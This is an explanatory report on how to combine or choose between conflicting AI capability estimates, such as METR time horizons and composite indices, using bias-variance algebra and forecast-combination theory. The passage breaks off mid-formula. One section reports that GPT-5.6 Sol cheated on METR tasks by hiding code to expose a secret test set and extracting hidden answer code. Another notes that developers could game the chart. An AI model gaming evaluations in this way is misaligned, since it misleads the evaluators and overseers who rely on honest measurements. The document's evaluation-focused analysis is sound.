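# Combining or Choosing Among AI Capability Estimates That Disagree

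## What a capability estimate is and why two can disagree

An AI capability estimate is a figure for how well an AI model can do some kind of work, such as writing software or answering science questions. To produce one, researchers give the model tasks, score its output and summarise the scores. Companies quote these figures when they release a model, and forecasters use them to project future capabilities. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, expect regulators to rely heavily on test results when deciding which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act.

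Several organisations publish capability estimates, and their figures often differ by more than chance would explain. Whether to combine two estimates or choose between them depends on why they differ.

### From answers to a claim

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. Software called a harness connects the model to the tasks and gives it prompts, tools and memory. When Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs this benchmark, each model attempts each task three times. Automated tests check every attempt, and the score is the fraction of attempts that pass.

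Many answers are harder to check. For HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 exam questions with open answers, Artificial Analysis uses a second language model to check whether each answer matches the reference. For part of the grade on AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated office projects, language models compare the work of two competitors and pick the better. Artificial Analysis computes an Elo rating, the rating system used in chess, from the wins and losses. It then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so an Elo of 1,500 becomes a score of 0.5.

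Scoring rules also reflect decisions about what matters. In AutomationBench-AA, which covers routine work across business software, a model that meets nine of ten objectives but breaks one prohibition scores zero for the task. Another rule might have given it 90%.

A score of 60% on Terminal-Bench describes a model's performance on 66 tasks under one harness. Calling the model good at programming also assumes that those tasks represent programming in general. Whether they do is a question of construct validity, which Eriksson and colleagues, who reviewed about 110 critical studies of benchmarks, count among the field's systemic problems. In this report, an estimator is the whole procedure that turns a model's behaviour into a capability figure: tasks, test conditions, scoring and statistics. Two estimators can therefore use the same benchmark and still give different figures.

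### Three estimators

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by fitting results from 41 benchmarks to one general scale (*Overview*). Scores are measured in points, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Methodology*).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Human experts have also done most of these tasks while being timed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in expert working time, at which the model is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

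The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on nine benchmarks, reported out of 100. The benchmarks fall into four groups (knowledge work, coding, science and general ability), and each group gets a quarter of the weight.

The ECI and the Intelligence Index are both composite indices, meaning that each condenses a model's results on several benchmarks into one figure.

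### Four sources of disagreement

Two estimates of the same model can differ because of **noise**, which is error that varies from one measurement to the next and averages out with repetition. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. A METR researcher told Lee that one more or one fewer task in the suite might have moved the estimate to around 8 or 20 hours.

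Repeating tasks and adding new ones reduce different parts of the noise in an estimate. METR runs every task six times, which evens out the luck of single attempts. But on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Further runs can average out luck only on the tasks with mixed results. Luck also enters through the choice of tasks, and METR has to add tasks to reduce that part of the noise. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

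**Different test conditions.** During the same revision, METR moved its tests from the Vivaria software framework to Inspect and ran several models on the same tasks under both. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 122 and 164. In a task-by-task comparison, o3's success rate was significantly higher under Vivaria, so the framework probably explains some of its gap. METR reports no such finding for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose larger gap may be mostly noise. On the enlarged suite, o3's two time horizons were nearly equal (116 and 119 minutes), which suggests that the framework's effect depends on the tasks.

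Organisations also disagree about which test conditions are right. Artificial Analysis aims to test all models under identical conditions. METR first tries each model on a small set of practice tasks and picks a harness that suits it. A model that does poorly in a standard harness and well in a tailored one will therefore look weaker in Artificial Analysis's results than in METR's. Neither organisation could close this gap by rerunning its own test, because the gap comes from the difference in method and not from a mistake.

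Two estimates can disagree because they measure different abilities. Machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka reports that Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 overall on version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, but 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. An estimate based only on knowledge work would be about three times as high as one based only on science, and both would be right. The total also depends on how the abilities are weighted. If science counted for 40% and the other three groups for 20% each, the same results would give a total of about 23.4. These weights do change between versions. As recently as version 4.3, Artificial Analysis gave agents and general ability 30% each, and coding and scientific reasoning 20% each.

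The spread is just as wide within a single profession. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the company's own research work, coding agents working alone succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. METR's latest round of tests, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included work that calls for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review.

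This kind of disagreement is easy to miss when two estimates share a unit. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had even odds of succeeding at a task of about 12 hours. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks of only two to four hours. The models differ, but the later date should favour OpenAI's agents. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that extrapolating METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research. That is a fair warning about real research, but METR could still be right about its own tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. METR warns that most jobs are messier, and that the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks.

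**Different scales.** *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a person who answers six questions out of ten correctly is not necessarily 50% better at mathematics than one who answers four. The questions might be bunched at one level of difficulty, so that a small difference in skill produces a large difference in scores. Near the top of a benchmark, a large difference in skill produces a small difference in scores. Lee notes that leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024 on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, and that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. The benchmark is saturated, which means the best models score so high that it no longer separates them, however much they still differ.

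The same progress can look slow on one scale and explosive on another. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. At that rate, a rise from 140 to 150 corresponds to a fourfold increase in the time horizon. A reader who treated both figures as percentages would report growth of 7% from one and 300% from the other. Epoch AI warns that absolute ECI values mean nothing by themselves, so the 7% is meaningless. More test runs can't settle a disagreement of this sort, but converting between the scales can if both estimators track the same ability.

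Of the four, then, only noise shrinks with repetition.

### Bias, noise and the question at hand

Differences in the conditions or abilities measured become errors only once someone has decided what the estimate is for. If a reader wants to know about research in general but the estimate covers only tidy programming tasks, it may be too high every time. This is bias, which is error that recurs in the same direction however often the measurement is repeated. Mistakes can also cause bias. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a statistical error in its calculations. Rerunning the tasks would not have removed the error, and correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

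METR's correction changed the horizons of older models less than those of newer ones, so the error had exaggerated the growth between them. Such a change in an estimator's bias over time is called drift.

Drift matters because people use these estimates to measure both the level of a model's capability at one time and the change, or how much capability has grown between two times. An estimator can be good for one and bad for the other, and a little algebra shows why.

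Let θ be a model's true capability and X an estimator's reading of it. The error, X − θ, is the sum of a bias b and a random part e that averages zero. Squaring the error gives b² + 2be + e². Over many readings the middle term averages zero, and the average of e² is the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Hence:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

We can estimate a change in capability by subtracting an earlier reading, θ₁ + b + e₁, from a later one, θ₂ + b + e₂. The result is (θ₂ − θ₁) + (e₂ − e₁). The constant bias b cancels, but the random errors remain. If those errors are independent, their variances add, so the mean squared error of the estimated change is twice the variance of one reading. If the bias drifts between the two readings, the difference between its two values also remains in the result.

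Suppose two estimators use the same scale. Estimator A has a bias of +8 and a standard deviation of 2. Estimator B has no bias and a standard deviation of 6. When they estimate the level, A's mean squared error is 8² + 2² = 68 and B's is 0² + 6² = 36. When they estimate the change, with independent errors, A's is 2 × 2² = 8 and B's is 2 × 6² = 72.

| Estimator | Bias | Standard deviation | Mean squared error, level | Mean squared error, change |
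|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8 | 2 | 68 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 36 | 72 |

So although B is the better estimator of how capable a model is, A is better by a factor of nine at estimating how much capability has grown. Suppose true capability rises from 100 to 110. A's readings will fall near 108 and 118, both about eight points too high, but their difference is right. B's readings are right on average, but if the first is six points low and the second six points high, B shows 94 and 116, a gain of 22 instead of 10.

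Repeated readings would help B far more than A. With nine independent readings at each date, B's mean squared error for the change falls from 72 to 8, the same as for a single pair of readings from A. Averaging nine readings from A reduces its mean squared error for the level only from 68 to about 64.4, because 64 of that error comes from bias, which averaging does not reduce.

If anyone knew that A's bias was +8, they could subtract 8 from every reading and use A for both questions, with a mean squared error of 4 for the level. But nobody observes true capability directly, so biases are hard to measure, and changes in them are even harder to detect.

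People can handle conflicting estimates in four broad ways. They can use one estimator the same way every time, trusting that its bias stays constant and cancels out of comparisons. They can average several estimators, hoping that errors in opposite directions offset one another. They can fit all the benchmarks to one statistical scale, as Epoch AI does, so that results from easy and hard tests are comparable. Or they can keep the estimates separate and pick whichever suits the question, which in the example would mean using B for the level and A for the change.

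## The case for one estimator applied the same way every time

Someone who mainly wants to know how fast AI is improving could apply one estimator to every model in the same way, without worrying about whether its estimates are consistently too high or too low. In the earlier example, estimator A's eight-point bias cancels out when measuring the change between two models, but only if both estimates come from A.

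Suppose an analyst takes the first reading from the unbiased estimator B and the second from A. True capability rises from 100 to 110, but the readings are about 100 and 118, which suggests a gain of 18. The error in the measured change includes A's full bias and the random errors of both estimators, so its mean squared error is 8² + 2² + 6² = 104. Using A for both readings gives 8, and using B for both gives 72, so mixing the estimators is worse than using either one consistently.

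Mixing estimators also lets an analyst choose which result to report. Measuring with B first and A second gives an average gain of 18, the reverse order gives 2, and using either one both times gives 10. An analyst who expects rapid progress can report 18 and a sceptic can report 2. Neither has to be dishonest, since there is nearly always a respectable reason to prefer one test to another. Committing to one estimator before the results arrive removes that choice.

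The same commitment makes forecasts checkable, because a forecaster who could switch to a new measure each month would seldom have to admit an error. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher revisits forecasts about software engineering made when Claude Opus 4.5 held the longest measured time horizon, about five hours. The earlier trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. About a month after making the forecasts, the researcher already thought they were much too conservative.

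### House effects in opinion polls

Opinion polling offers a precedent. Each company has a steady lean, which statisticians call its house effect. Free Range Statistics' *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017) estimated that the pollster Bauer Media Insights overstated the Green vote by about four percentage points.

Suppose support for the Greens holds steady at 10%. One pollster always reports 10% and another always reports 14%. If only the first publishes in May and only the second in June, a chart of all the polls shows a four-point rise that never happened. A chart of either pollster's results alone would be flat.

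Polling experts usually go further, though. In *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (2005), the Stanford researcher Simon Jackman combined five series of polls from the 2004 Australian election campaign, using a statistical model that corrects for each organisation's house effect while it tracks voter support over time. He reports that the result is less biased and more precise than any single poll. So the precedent supports consistency only up to a point. Comparing raw figures from different pollsters is a mistake, but once a statistician can estimate the house effects, discarding four of the five series wastes information.

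Following a single source makes most sense when nobody can estimate how each source leans, and AI comes closer to that situation than polling does. Pollsters ask the same electorate much the same question and report in the same unit, whereas AI estimators differ in their tasks and often in their units. Elections also expose errors that pollsters share, and AI capability has no equivalent check. *House effects in New Zealand voting intention polls* (Free Range Statistics, 2017) found that all three pollsters it compared seemed to underestimate the New Zealand First vote in 2011 and 2014. Comparing the three with one another could not have revealed this before the votes came in.

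The New Zealand polls also illustrate a risk of following a single source. One pollster began to include an online sample, so Free Range Statistics had to let that pollster's house effect change from that date. A reader who followed only that pollster might have mistaken the change of method for a change in opinion.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to track AI progress with one consistent measure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

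METR starts by paying experts to attempt the tasks and taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds, and the longest take about 30 hours. If METR has no usable time for a task, it relies on an expert's estimate.

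A model then attempts every task several times, and METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. METR groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

The next step is to fit a curve. Let t be the time a task takes a person, p the model's chance of success and h the model's 50% time horizon. The curve is logistic, which means that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises:

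ln(p / (1 − p)) = s × log₂(h / t)

The slope s is how much the log-odds fall each time task length doubles. METR's software searches for the h and s that best match the observed successes and failures. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is 50%. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

On the original suite of 170 tasks, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and its 80% time horizon was 27 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Going from 27 minutes to 289 takes log₂(289 / 27), or about 3.42, doublings. Hence:

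s = 1.39 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41

Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds of success by about two-thirds. The curve gives the model a 60% chance on tasks of about 145 minutes, 40% at 578 minutes and still 31% at about 19 hours.

This shallow slope makes the time horizon sensitive to small differences in performance. Near the middle of the curve, raising the success rate by ten percentage points doubles the time horizon. For example, a model with the same slope that succeeded on 60% of the 289-minute tasks, instead of 50%, would have a time horizon of 578 minutes.

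The 80% and 50% figures both come from the same h and s, so one is not an independent check on the other. Thomas Kwa explained in a January 2026 note for METR that a model's 80% time horizon can fall when the model improves on the hardest tasks. The extra successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve, including the part that covers short tasks.

### Why METR trusts the trend more than the level

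If METR's contractors all took 1.5 times as long as the experts a reader has in mind, every task time t would be too large by a factor of 1.5, and so would every time horizon h, but the ratio between two models' horizons would stay the same. On a logarithmic scale, a constant percentage error is a constant offset, like estimator A's eight points.

Luck in the choice of tasks also partly cancels. Tasks that take people the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI models, and a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's time horizon. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors for different models are highly correlated, and they are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's figure. If r is the correlation between the random errors of two readings, the mean squared error of the change between them is 2 × (1 − r) × variance. Estimator A's figure was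 8 with independent errors and would be 4 with a correlation of 0.5.

In his note, Kwa makes the same argument about how METR turns human attempts into task lengths. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would have raised average task times by about 25%, and counting failed attempts would have raised them further. He wrote that these were judgement calls and that "the most important thing was to be consistent". He admitted that he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true time horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He stands by the long-run slope, though. With one doubling every seven months, even a tenfold error in every time horizon estimate would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about 23 months.

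Outsiders can check much of this, because METR publishes its analysis code and the results of its test runs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used that data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* to recalculate the time horizons of 26 models. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape from the data, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises in nearly a straight line elsewhere. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains on METR's chart.

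Their curves were also better than METR's type of curve at predicting results outside the data used for fitting. For models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original confidence intervals. But when Nguyen and Fithian gave each model an ability score without converting it to minutes, and then rescaled the scores, the results almost matched METR's figures. So METR's chart seems to track ability on these tasks quite well, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading.

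This kind of checking is limited because, according to METR, about 85% of the tasks are private. Outsiders can examine the statistics but not most of what the models had to do. A fixed method also doesn't determine which models get tested. METR promises to publish any estimate it can stand behind once a model is public, but it doesn't have the capacity to test them all. Its tracker lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a time horizon.

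### At the ceiling of the task suite

Using the same estimator every time does not guarantee that its error stays the same. To find the point where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks on both sides of that point, including many that the model fails. Strong models fail few of the available tasks. METR conceded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that even its enlarged suite was nearly saturated.

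Claude Opus 4.6, with its interval of 5 to 66 hours, was an early sign that METR's task suite was nearing its limit. The next came in May, with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* relays a report from The Decoder that METR estimated the model's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people that long. "At least" refers to the limit of what the suite can measure, not to the interval's lower bound, which is 8.5 hours. METR now warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

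The two intervals overlap almost completely. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals imply, because the models are tested on the same tasks and share some of the resulting error, but the chart still shows little about how much better Mythos Preview is than Opus 4.6. The strongest models can also drop out of the trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, projects METR's trend forward and follows METR's rule of leaving out models with time horizons above 16 hours. The rule keeps unreliable figures out of the fit, but it also removes the models that would show whether the trend is bending.

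The ceiling brings new bias as well as noise. METR's March analysis found that a single person's time on a task is typically within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and an expert's estimate within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably too long, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. This hardly mattered for models before Claude Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, METR's rough correction lowers the 50% time horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain. If the correction is even roughly right, the estimator became more biased upwards even though METR kept applying it the same way.

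Near the edge, the fitted curve can also produce a lower time horizon from better results. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those odd failures on easy tasks, the curve could be steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

Longer tasks would let the estimator measure more capable models, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could take weeks off to attempt one. New tasks would also change the estimator, so anyone who wants consistency has to choose between keeping tasks that are too short and accepting that new estimates aren't directly comparable with old ones.

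### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test set. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

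How long the model's time horizon is depends on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Every way of handling attempts where the model cheats has a flaw. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model.

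METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. Having a rule fixed beforehand was useful in this case because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions for them, but readers might well have distrusted a rule chosen after the results were in.

But following the rule doesn't make the comparison fair. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. That could reflect ability or a greater tendency to cheat, which METR thinks also varies with its prompts and task wording. The scoring rule made little difference to comparisons when few models cheated, but once the rate differs between models, it lowers some scores much more than others and the bias no longer cancels.

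METR didn't treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. When its own estimator failed, it used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

### Witkin's criticism and METR's replies

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticizes the tasks and the human times used in the measure. He argues that we can learn almost nothing from METR's chart about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

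Witkin's first complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. Few of them penalize a single mistake, and none involves working with or against other agents. METR had rated its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors that separate them from hard real-world work. No model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and he thinks this should have been the headline result.

Kwa and colleagues had reported the same weakness, but they also found that performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of their tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This supports the estimated rate of improvement but does little to support the estimated level of capability. The finding also covers only the range of messiness in METR's own tasks, and comparisons with actual work, such as Naam's, raise further doubts.

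Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. He says that about a third of the tasks in HCAST, which supplies most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions. METR counts only 34 public tasks among the 228 in its enlarged suite. When METR left those out, most models' 50% time horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of machine-learning research tasks accounted for nearly all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR believes that the model is simply good at tasks of that type.

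Even if that is true, a few tasks moved the leading model's result by 40%. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, which decided the 2025 results. A developer that trained its models on similar tasks could score higher on METR's chart without a matching gain elsewhere. The longer METR keeps the same estimator, the more time developers have to do this, on purpose or not.

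Witkin criticizes the human times most harshly. METR recruited its testers mainly through its staff's professional network, and he calculates that each task had only about three successful attempts. He also objects that METR paid testers by the hour, which rewarded slow work, but METR added bonuses for success and for being the fastest, so the net effect is hard to determine. His objection to the sample is stronger. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make fixes to METR's own software. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer two hours, which is how METR tells readers to understand it.

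Nguyen and Fithian put the share of tasks with no measured human time at 29%, and among the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR measured human times for only five. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives reason to distrust the estimates that fill the gaps. Nobody METR hired finished the contributor's task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited, and both of them earned more if the number was higher. The contributor vouches for the honesty of both, but other pairs had the same incentive. The measured times may be too low on hard tasks, since METR averaged only successful attempts and usually stopped people at eight hours.

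METR's general answer is that errors of this kind barely affect the trend. Kwa's note points out that task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the lengths of the longest tasks were overestimated by a factor of two relative to the shortest, the count would be off by one doubling in 13.

The same error matters much more over a short period. On the original suite, time horizons rose from 56 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, about 2.4 doublings. If the time estimates for the long tasks were double their true values, and the later horizon was doubled as a result, the true increase would be 1.4 doublings. Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, since most of the longer tasks lack measured times.

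METR found such an error when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes. They had to use annotators' guesses of how long each fix would take. The guesses were too low, especially for the easiest fixes, which made weak models look weaker than they were. Time horizons appeared to double in about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks, and the researchers think the guesses explain part of the difference.

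METR has also applied the method to other fields and found similar exponential trends, at very different levels. In a comment that Transformer published, Witkin replies that many of the task times in those fields are also annotators' guesses. If he is right, the agreement between fields supports METR's trend less than it appears to, because the same kind of error could affect all of them.

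## The case for averaging several estimates

Anyone who relies on a single estimator is exposed to all of its flaws. Once METR's suite ran short of hard tasks, for example, a reader who followed only METR had no other estimate to use. In an average of five estimates, each one's error counts for only a fifth as much, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

In the earlier example, estimator A is biased upward by 8 points and has a standard deviation of 2, while estimator B has no bias and a standard deviation of 6. Suppose their errors are independent and an analyst takes the midpoint of the two estimates. The midpoint has a bias of 4, half of A's, and a variance of (2² + 6²) / 4 = 10. Its mean squared error for the level is 4² + 10 = 26, compared with 68 for A and 36 for B. The bias cancels in the change between two dates, so the midpoint's mean squared error for the change is 2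 × 10 = 20, much lower than B's 72 but higher than A's 8.

A short identity explains both results. For any set of estimates of the same quantity:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. For the level, A's and B's mean squared errors average 52 and their expected spread is 26, so their equal average has a mean squared error of 52 − 26 = 26. Since the spread is never negative, an equal average can't do worse than its members do on average. It can do worse than the best member, as it does for the change.

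Disagreement between estimators is therefore useful. Averaging two estimators that always give the same figure gains nothing. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves a similar result for forecasts given as probability distributions. If all the forecasts perform equally well, the best fixed weights are those that maximize the expected disagreement.

### Choosing the weights

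Much of the theory comes from economic forecasting. In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), J. M. Bates and Clive Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and got a lower mean squared error than either set had alone. They gave the first forecast a weight of w and the second 1 − w, and chose w to make the variance of the combined error as small as possible:

w = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

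Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two errors and r is the correlation between them. When the errors are independent, r is zero and each forecast's weight is proportional to one over its variance. This inverse-variance weighting gives A a weight of 36 / 40 = 0.9 and B 0.1.

These weights are a poor choice for estimating the level. The combined bias is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and the variance is 0.9² × 4 + 0.1² × 36 = 3.6, so the mean squared error is about 55, twice that of the equal average and worse than using B alone. The formula gives A more weight because its variance is lower, but it leaves out A's bias. Bates and Granger assumed unbiased forecasts and advised forecasters to correct any bias first. Forecasters could do this by comparing old forecasts with what happened.

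If the analyst replaces each variance with the mean squared error, A's weight falls to 36 / (68 + 36), or about 0.35. No other fixed weights do better for the level, but they do badly for the change:

| Weights on A and B | Mean squared error, level | Mean squared error, change |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 68 | 8 |
| B alone | 36 | 72 |
| Equal (0.5 and 0.5) | 26 | 20 |
| Inverse variance (0.9 and 0.1) | 55.4 | 7.2 |
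| Inverse mean squared error (0.35 and 0.65) | 23.5 | 31.7 |

So an analyst who wants to estimate both the level and the change needs two sets of weights. Equal weights are second best for the level and third best for the change, but using them requires no knowledge of A or B.

Correlated errors can make the formula assign a negative weight. If A's and B's errors had a correlation of 0.5, A's weight would be 1.07 and B's would be −0.07. This makes sense in theory, because when B is unusually high, A probably is too, and subtracting a little of B corrects for it. But the index would then fall when a model did better on test B, which would be hard to defend.

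With more than two estimators, the weights are:

w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

Σ is the table of the variances and covariances of the errors, and 1 is a column of ones. The analyst needs five variances and ten correlations for five estimators, and 55 numbers in all for ten estimators.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Robert Clemen's review of about 200 publications, *Combining forecasts: A review and annotated bibliography* (1989), found that combining forecasts almost always improved accuracy and that simple averages often did as well as elaborate schemes. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes a later comparison by James Stock and Mark Watson (2004), in which the best weighting schemes often adapted little or not at all to the data. Stock and Watson called this the forecast combination puzzle.

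It is a puzzle because equal weights are one of the options that an optimal formula considers, so the optimum can't be worse. But the formula needs the true variances and correlations, and forecasters have only estimates of them. For the level, the mean squared error of an average of A and B with weight w on A is:

23.5 + 104 × (w − 0.35)²

Equal weights give an error about 2.5 higher than the best possible weights. An analyst who estimates w from past data and typically misses the best value by more than about 0.15 would do better with equal weights.

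*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, cites work by Graham Elliott showing that the largest possible gain over equal weights is often too small to make up for the error in estimating the weights. Equal weights are optimal when all the errors have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), an estimated weight is often further from the true optimum than an equal weight would have been. The paper also notes that weights that suited the past can be wrong for the present after a structural break, which is a change in the process that generates the data.

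In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) attribute the simple average's strong record partly to how forecasters run the comparison. They show that when combined forecasts are produced in the usual way, accuracy tests can have too little power to detect that one combination is better than another, so forecasters keep the simple average by default. More efficient ways of estimating the combination avoid this problem where they are feasible. In economics, then, equal weights may be easier to beat than they look.

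That defence of estimated weights doesn't carry over easily to AI. Economists can score old forecasts against what happened, but estimates of AI capability can't be checked this way, and new kinds of model arrive often enough to disrupt any pattern the weights rely on. *A Kernel Score Perspective* treats equal performance as a plausible default when forecasters are unsure how the forecasts compare, as people estimating AI capability seem to be.

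Equal weighting still requires deciding what counts as one estimator. For example, METR's 50% and 80% time horizons come from the same fitted curve, so counting them as two estimators doubles the weight on METR's tasks without adding any evidence.

### Outliers and unexplained disagreement

A single bad estimate can change an average a lot. Suppose five estimates are 98, 100, 101, 103 and 148. Their mean is 110, higher than four of the five. The median, the middle value, is 101. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping the 98 and the 148 gives a trimmed mean of about 101.3.

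Both methods protect against a mistake in one estimator, such as a broken harness. They also assume that the majority is right, which is doubtful when benchmarks are saturated. Four estimators without hard tasks could agree closely because they have all hit their ceilings, while a fifth with harder tasks detects a real jump in capability. The median would then discard the only informative estimate. With two estimators, neither method helps, since the median of two values is their mean.

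Random-effects meta-analysis, which medical researchers use to combine clinical trials, keeps every estimate but treats unexplained disagreement as a source of uncertainty. Each estimate i has a standard error sᵢ from noise. The method adds a second variance, τ², for real differences between the estimators, such as different tasks or test conditions. Each estimate's weight is then proportional to:

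1 / (sᵢ² + τ²)

Suppose three estimators give values of 104, 110 and 122, each with a standard error of 3. If the values differed only because of noise, their mean of 112 would have a standard error of 3 / √3, or about 1.7, and a 95% confidence interval of about 109 to 115. But noise alone would give the values a variance of about 9, and their actual variance is 84. The method attributes the other 75 to τ², which raises the standard error of the mean to √(84 / 3), or about 5.3, and widens the interval to about 102 to 122. Three estimators are also too few to estimate τ² well, and the usual correction, a t distribution with two degrees of freedom, widens the interval to about 89 to 135.

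As τ² grows, the weights become more equal, because precision matters less when estimators differ for reasons other than noise. With a τ² of 64, A's share of the combined weight of A and B would fall from 0.9 to about 0.6. The method still assumes that the estimators' biases scatter around zero, so if all three estimates are too high, the combined estimate will also be too high, despite its wider interval.

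### The limit set by shared errors

Averaging removes only the errors that estimators don't share. If each estimator's error has a standard deviation of s, and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance of the mean of n estimators is:

s²[r + (1 − r) / n]

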